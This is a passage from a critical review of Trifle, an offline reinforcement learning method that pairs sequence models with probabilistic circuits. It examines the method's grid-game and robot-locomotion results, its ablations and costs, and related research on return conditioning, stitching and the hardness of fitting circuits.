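The robots' movements are close to deterministic, so Liu and colleagues tested the multi-step version on two small grid games in which moves can go wrong. In Taxi, a driver must pick up a passenger and deliver them. The driver loses 1 point for each action and gains 20 for a delivery. Hitting a wall loses a further 4 points, hitting the boundary 5, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off 10. A trip fails if the delivery takes more than 300 steps. Besides the two 2021 methods, the authors tested Dichotomy of Control, a method for random environments. The results are averages over 1,000 trips.

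| Method | Return | Illegal actions per trip | Failed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step Trifle | −57 | 0.38 | 2% |
| Single-step Trifle | −99 | 0.14 | 11% |
| Dichotomy of Control | −146 | 0 | 28% |
| Trajectory Transformer | −182 | 2.57 | 34% |
| Decision Transformer | −388 | 14.2 | 66% |
| Logged trips | −128 | 2.41 | 0% |

The Decision Transformer came last even though the authors tried six target returns and reported its best result. Much of multi-step Trifle's lead comes from finishing trips more often. A failed trip loses at least 300 points, so failures account for at least 102 of the 182 points that the Trajectory Transformer lost on average.

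The log has no failures because the authors kept only the first 1,000 trips that a Q-learning agent completed successfully. The log's average of −128 therefore overstates how well that agent performed, and it is misleading to compare it with the averages of methods whose failures count. The selection can also distort what the models learn. Slips that ruin a trip are more likely to be missing from the log than harmless ones, so slips look less dangerous than they are. A circuit that fits the log perfectly will reproduce this error. The size of the error depends on how many trips the authors discarded, which they do not report.

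The authors also measured the correlation between predicted and actual returns, which was 0.67 for multi-step Trifle, 0.52 for the Trajectory Transformer and 0.41 for single-step Trifle. They expected this order because single-step Trifle relies on the poor labels and the Trajectory Transformer samples the states that multi-step Trifle sums out. A correlation measures only whether predictions rise with returns, so the predictions could still be too high throughout.

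Single-step Trifle earned far more than the Trajectory Transformer, which the authors had not expected. They suggest that the Trajectory Transformer estimates values better but fails to sample good actions. Such a failure would be surprising in a game with six actions, because they write elsewhere that sampling and rejecting works well when a program can enumerate the actions. It could happen, though, if good actions were rare in the log.

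FrozenLake, the other game, is more random. The agent moves in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slips to one side. To make the log, the authors took a trained agent with an average return of 0.7 and replaced some of its choices with random ones.

| Method | 30% random choices | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step Trifle | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Single-step Trifle | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
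| Trajectory Transformer | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Trifle leads every other method only on the worst data. The Trajectory Transformer matches it when 30% of choices are random, and Dichotomy of Control matches it at 50%. If a run scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, as in the standard game, chance alone can easily produce gaps of 0.02 over 1,000 runs. Trifle's lead of 0.14 over Dichotomy of Control on the worst data is much too large to be explained this way. But the authors don't report the spread between separately trained models for either game, so the uncertainty from training is unknown.

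The two versions of Trifle score almost the same on FrozenLake, even though summing out the intermediate states made a large difference in Taxi and should matter most when moves are random.

### Limits on joint forces

A circuit can also account for restrictions that were unknown during training. To test this, Liu and colleagues capped the force on the robots' foot joints at 0.5 and used the medium-expert logs. On HalfCheetah they capped only the front joints, because capping all the foot joints made every method perform much worse.

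| Robot | Trifle | Trajectory Transformer | Trifle's lead | Lead without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 81.9 ± 4.8 | 77.8 ± 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Hopper | 109.6 ± 2.4 | 100.0 ± 4.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | 105.1 ± 2.3 | 103.6 ± 4.9 | 1.5 | 7.4 |

Either method can easily obey the cap, because the program never samples a force above 0.5, but performing well under the cap is harder. A left-to-right model may choose a hip force that works only with a strong push from the foot, because it doesn't account for the cap until it samples the foot force. Trifle's circuit can average over the permitted foot forces when it evaluates the hip force.

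The authors write that Trifle does significantly better on all three robots. With 12 runs per method, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points on HalfCheetah, 1.4 on Hopper and 1.6 on Walker2d. The Hopper result is therefore clear, the HalfCheetah result is borderline, and the Walker2d result could easily be due to chance. Trifle's lead grew under the cap on two robots and shrank on the third.

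The authors present their experiment with force limits as a step towards safe reinforcement learning. A force limit is an easy case because a program can check it before acting. They did not test a rule such as "never enter this area", which is harder because it concerns future states that the program can only predict.

### Whether exactness is what helps

These results show that adding a circuit improves a sequence model, but not whether the exactness of the circuit's answers is the reason. Liu and colleagues address this with an experiment on the taxi log. They learned the value of each action under the logged policy by standard policy evaluation, which updates each estimate from the next reward and the next estimate, and used these values in the Trajectory Transformer. Its return rose from −182 to −157 when they used the values to reweight the proposed actions, to −147 when they substituted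 the values for the model's own estimates, and to −138 when they did both. Since single-step Trifle reached −99, they conclude that filtering with exact inference is much more effective.

The comparison changes too many things to support that conclusion. The learned values and the return-to-go labels both measure what an action earns under the logged policy. A taxi action has only one component, so Trifle has no others to sum over. An ordinary network could give the probability of a high return for each of the six actions. Part of the gap may come from how the filter weights actions. The authors used the exponential of each action's value, so an action whose value is ten points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. They report no test with gentler weights.

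Taxi is also small enough to solve without a circuit. It has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 starting arrangements of taxi, passenger and destination. A program could estimate from the log how often each move does not go as intended, then plan by dynamic programming with exact sums. The authors did not include this natural baseline.

A better test of exactness would keep the circuit and replace its exact sums with averages over samples drawn from it. The learned distribution would stay the same, so any drop in the score would measure how much exactness improves it. Repeating the test with more samples would show how quickly the difference disappears.

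One could test whether Trifle needs a circuit at all by training a neural network to predict the return from the state and the first few components of an action. The network would not have to sum over the missing components, because the logged data already include the returns that followed each partial action. If the network matched Trifle on the locomotion tasks, Trifle's benefit there would come from judging partial actions, which any good predictor can do. The authors do not report this experiment. A circuit has the clearest advantage over such a network when forces are limited, because the network would have learned averages over unrestricted forces and might need retraining for each new limit.

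### Cost, limitations and review

Trifle chooses actions more slowly than the Trajectory Transformer, the method it builds on. With a horizon of 5 steps, Trifle needs 1.5 seconds per action and the Trajectory Transformer needs 0.5. With a horizon of 15, they need 1.8 and 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues attribute a constant 1.45 seconds per decision to the circuit, but this does not fit their own timings, in which Trifle is slower by 1.0 and 0.6 seconds. The circuit's running time grows in proportion to the number of action components. Training the circuit adds little time, since it takes 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, while the Transformer takes 6 to 12 hours.

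The two limitations the authors name are that Trifle depends on an accurate circuit and that current software for circuits is less efficient than software for neural networks. They also warn that Trifle could imitate malicious behaviour in a log, and they recommend training only on trusted data. They do not report how well their circuits fit the logs, so readers cannot tell whether a poor fit explains the weaker results, such as Hopper medium, where Trifle with TT scores 12 points below Decision Diffuser.

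Liu and colleagues presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024 before NeurIPS accepted it for its main track. Reviewers at such conferences judge a paper's argument and evidence but rarely rerun its experiments. The code is public, but no other team appears to have published a replication. The claim of seven best scores passed review and remains in the February 2025 revision.

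## What other studies say about the limits of offline reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues blame the weak results of sequence models on inference. They argue that the model has learned which actions are good, but a program cannot extract them efficiently. Other researchers have blamed conditioning on returns, the lack of good runs in the logged data, or the use of large sequence models at all. Some of these explanations are compatible with Trifle, but others would make its circuit unnecessary.

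### Conditioning on luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the Decision Transformer on a gambling task with three actions that appear equally often in the training data. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. A network that conditions on a reward of 1 picks the safe action two-thirds of the time and this gamble one-third of the time, for an average of −0.17. More data or a larger network would not help, because two-thirds and one-third are the correct conditional probabilities.

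Exact inference would not help either, since a probabilistic circuit would give the same answer. Trifle avoids the mistake by comparing expected returns, and with only three actions, any network that predicts average rewards can do that.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, measured how far such a policy can fall short of the return it aims for. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that

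average shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε limits the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the probability that a logged run reaches the target return. Without randomness, the shortfall is zero. With 100 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 120, more than the 100 points a run can earn. The bound describes the worst case, and the shortfall will be smaller on many tasks.

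Choosing a more modest target does not always help. Suppose the better of two actions returns 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the log, while the other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of the log, so a program that conditions on success picks each action half the time. It gets an average return of 0.5, while always picking the better action would give 0.9. If the program instead requires an expected return of at least 0.5, as in Trifle's target distribution, only the better action remains.

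Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into clusters and trains the cluster labels to be useless for predicting what the environment does next. It then replaces each run's return with an average for its cluster. Out of a maximum of 1, Paster and colleagues report that ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for ordinary return-conditioning.

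*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which Liu and colleagues later used as a baseline, trains a network to summarise the rest of a run in a hidden variable z. A second network predicts actions from z, the state and the history. A penalty discourages z from carrying information about the next state or reward beyond what the history and current action give. This lets z record the agent's later actions, but not whether it was lucky. To act, the program samples many values of z, estimates the return for each and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The estimate is provably correct if z carries none of the penalised information, the logged data match the environment and the networks fit the data perfectly.

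This constraint would also prevent the error in the traffic-light example. The logged driver goes only on green, so a z that recorded "the driver goes" would reveal the colour of the light in advance. A permitted z can record a way of responding to the light, such as going on green and waiting on red, and the value of that response is correctly 5. Multi-step Trifle has no such constraint, though it still did much better than Dichotomy of Control in the taxi game. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not combine good parts of different runs, which may have hurt its performance on a log of mostly poor trips. Liu and colleagues call the two approaches orthogonal, and one could try to combine them.

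Researchers now treat the problem of luck as an established one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the "fundamental limitations" of the Decision Transformer, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels logged runs to make the method more robust to chance in games. But Paster and colleagues pointed out that most offline benchmarks, including the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, don't expose the problem because their environments are nearly deterministic. Trifle's evidence on luck therefore comes almost entirely from its two small grid games.

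### What conditioning does achieve

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what a program gains by conditioning on success if it does not find the best policy. Suppose every run either succeeds or fails. Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. In each state, the relative improvement is at least

(variance of the actions' success rates) / (their mean)²

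with both taken over the logged choices. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to just 50.005%. In the earlier example with four equally likely actions, one with a 0.9 chance of a high return and three with a 0.1 chance, it raises the rate from 0.3 to 0.7. Conditioning therefore does a lot when actions differ greatly and almost nothing when they are similar, which suggests why Trifle still benefits from a search afterwards.

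The guarantee applies to true success, whereas Trifle's correction term uses a return above a threshold. Russo treats such a threshold as a proxy that can separate actions more sharply but may favor actions with volatile returns. In an example with 100 actions, conditioning on fairly high thresholds improved the policy more than conditioning on the true objective did, but even higher thresholds made it worse than the policy that generated the logged data.

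Russo conditions on the true objective by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the earlier example, where A returns 100 one time in ten and B always returns 30, the success rates become 0.1 and 0.3. The program then picks B with probability 0.75 and gets an average return of 25, compared with 20 in the log. Trifle could use the same idea by replacing the probability of reaching v with the expected return given the partial action, which its circuit can also compute exactly. This would remove the need for a threshold but change the policy less. Liu and colleagues do not report such a variant.

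### Joining parts of different runs

A log of mediocre runs is hard to learn from even when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose the log contains two runs. One goes from A to M and then to a dead end, earning nothing, and the other goes from B to M and then to a goal worth 10. An agent at A should go to M and then to the goal, but the only return-to-go logged for leaving A is 0.

Combining runs in this way is called stitching. Methods that learn values by dynamic programming can do it, because they learn that M is worth 10 and then use this value to update A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave evidence that return-conditioned methods cannot do it in general, and *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for several cases. One proof shows that two environments with different rewards can produce the same states, actions and returns-to-go, so a method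 that learns only from these must fail in at least one environment.

Good runs can be extremely rare in the logged data. In a deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the better first action lets the agent earn 1 per step, but at each step the logged agent continues only one time in ten. The worse action lets it earn 0.5 per step, and the logged agent continues half the time. Only a target return above half the maximum makes the better action more likely, and with 20 steps, fewer than one logged run in ten billion reaches such a target. Expected returns are also misleading here, because the logged agent earns on average about 0.11 after the better action and 0.5 after the worse one.

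Value learning is limited by the need for Bellman completeness, which means its network must be able to represent the update of every value function it can express. Zhou and colleagues constructed tasks where this condition forces the network to grow in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number of neurons, provided the log includes optimal runs. To supply missing optimal runs, they learn models of the environment and the behaviour policy, simulate new runs and train a return-conditioned policy on them.

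Single-step Trifle relies on the return-to-go labels, so it inherits the stitching problem. Multi-step Trifle uses predicted rewards and could in principle find the path from A through M to the goal, but exact inference does not guarantee this. A circuit that reproduced the log perfectly would give that path zero probability, because no run took it. The circuit has to generalise by learning that what follows M does not depend on how the agent got there. A simulator that predicts each state from only the previous state and action has this independence built in.

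### Extracting a policy and acting in unfamiliar states

Value-based methods also have to extract a policy from their estimates of how good each action is, and how they do this often affects the score more than how they learned the estimates. A common approach is to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to the valuable ones. Adjusting the policy in the direction that increases the estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the logged actions, often works better.

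This supports Liu and colleagues' view that a trained model can contain information that the policy does not use, but the better procedure does not require exact probabilities. Their locomotion table includes one such method, TD3+BC, which averaged 75.3 against Trifle's 83.1. The two methods also learn their estimates differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to extraction alone. In the taxi game, Liu and colleagues compared Trifle with exponential weighting, which resembles the weaker procedure.

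Another obstacle is that a policy reaches unfamiliar states once it starts acting. Probabilistic circuits and the auxiliary models used to compute the inference-time optimality score have no more information about these states than a neural network trained on the same log.

Newer benchmarks test these difficulties more directly. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced 85 datasets designed to test stitching, long tasks and control under randomness, among other things. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports all its experiments on versions of these tasks, including a standard set of 50 that covers locomotion and object manipulation. Trifle's experiments include none of them, and OGBench appeared a year after the first version of the Trifle paper. OGBench's random environments would now be a natural place to test whether summing out future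 states helps in larger tasks.

### Whether the large model is necessary

Omori and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with an imitation network that learned from only the 10% of runs with the highest returns. The imitation network had about half as many parameters and took about a third as long to train. They used the same nine locomotion tasks from the D4RL collection as Liu and colleagues, but moved each run's total reward to its last step because earlier work had found the Decision Transformer strongest when rewards are sparse.

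The last column below gives the scores that Liu and colleagues copied from earlier work for imitation of the best 10%.

| Log | Decision Transformer | Imitating the best 10% (2025) | Imitating the best 10% (earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.7 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.4 | 111.5 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.9 | 109.2 | 109.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.5 |
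| Hopper medium | 73.4 | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 73.3 | 77.7 | 75.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.5 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 71.6 | 93.5 | 75.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 65.2 | 72.7 | 62.5 |
| Average | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.0 |

Imitation scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine logs, and averaged 78.22 against 75.39. Most of the lead comes from Hopper medium-replay. On the other eight logs, the average lead is only 0.4 points, well within the variation between seeds. Imitation, a much simpler method, can therefore match the Decision Transformer, but these results don't show that it is reliably better.

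The two imitation columns should nearly agree, because imitation uses rewards only to select runs, and moving the rewards to the last step leaves each run's total unchanged. Yet the scores on Hopper medium-replay differ by 17.6 points, more than any gain that Liu and colleagues report from adding Trifle. Implementation details can evidently affect scores on these tasks a great deal, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable.

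With that caution, the 2025 scores can be compared with Trifle's. On the six logs where Liu and colleagues report Trifle with the Decision Transformer, it averages 73.1, and imitation of the best runs averages 73.0. The circuit therefore only brings this base model level with a method that takes much less compute. Trifle with the Trajectory Transformer beats imitation on all nine logs, by 4.9 points on average. A gain over a weak base model is thus poor evidence of a method's worth, but imitating the best runs is not enough to explain Trifle's best results.

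Other findings on the Decision Transformer are mixed. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that giving the network the full history of returns-to-go, as is usual, is unnecessary and lowers its performance. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) used logs of a four-legged robot and labelled the best quarter of runs 1 and the rest 0. On the medium-expert log, the Decision Transformer scored 120.6, outscoring two value-based methods that scored 103.4 and 86.0.

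The Decision Transformer's score on that log fell to 90.2 with the original, more detailed rewards. This fits the explanation from Omori and colleagues that, when rewards are sparse, the return label mainly identifies which runs the network should imitate. But on the medium-replay log, the detailed rewards raised its score from 66.3 to 88.1, so selecting good runs cannot fully explain the results. Caunhye and Jeewa did not test imitation of the best runs.

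Wang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expressive Models Truly Necessary for Offline RL?*, also question whether offline reinforcement learning needs large models. Their planner uses networks with only two layers. It predicts a distant sub-goal from the current state and the target, repeats the process to fill in nearer sub-goals, then uses a policy trained to reach them. They report the best results to date on D4RL, with the largest advantage on long, multi-stage tasks.

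Skipping steps avoids part of the problem that Trifle uses a circuit to solve. A network that learns to predict the state ten steps ahead directly has learned one particular marginal from examples, so there is no need to sum over the nine states in between. According to Peharz, an ordinary network learns to answer only one or a few queries, whereas a circuit can answer many because it represents the whole joint distribution. This gives a circuit an advantage when limits, such as those on the robots' joint forces, appear only after training.

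### How well a circuit can fit the log

A circuit's flexibility is useful only if the circuit describes the log accurately. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that even finding a rough approximation can be intractable. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any error below 1/4, it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution with any model that has tractable marginals, including any new circuit design of this kind.

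The proof starts from a logical formula and asks whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it. Leland and Choi add a yes-or-no variable Y and construct a uniform distribution over all the satisfying assignments, each with Y = 1, plus one dummy assignment with Y = 0. If the formula has m solutions, then

P(Y = 1) = m / (m + 1)

P(Y = 1) is 0 if there are no solutions and at least 1/2 otherwise. An approximation with an error below 1/4 must therefore put this probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. Since the model can compute marginals quickly, computing P(Y = 1) would solve the original problem.

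Trifle's theorem shows that one question stays hard to answer even when a simple circuit describes the data perfectly. Leland and Choi show that finding an accurate circuit is hard for some data. Both results concern the worst case, so neither shows that practical data, such as a log of robot movements, is hard to handle.

Their analysis also shows that a small overall error does not guarantee accurate marginals for rare events. Suppose an action in some state makes up 1% of the data, and half of those cases have a high return. A circuit with a total variation error of only 0.005 could give the chance of a high return as 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. Trifle's correction term is a conditional probability of this kind, and it matters most when good actions are rare.

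Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, write that larger circuits often bring diminishing returns, because training becomes harder and the fit stops improving. Latent variable distillation, which Trifle uses, is one response. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) tries another, using reinforcement learning to design the circuits, which reverses Trifle's use of circuits for reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms for designing circuits make a series of locally best choices that they cannot undo.

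Sidheekh and Natarajan themselves address a restriction in the sum nodes, whose weights are normally the same for every input. They divide the inputs into regions and use a different part of the circuit for each. This makes the circuit more flexible, but its answers may no longer be exact. A region such as "x is less than y" links two variables that a product node has to treat separately, so the program can no longer sum over them one at a time. They propose either accepting upper and lower bounds instead of exact answers, or allowing only regions that separate the variables in the same way as the circuit.
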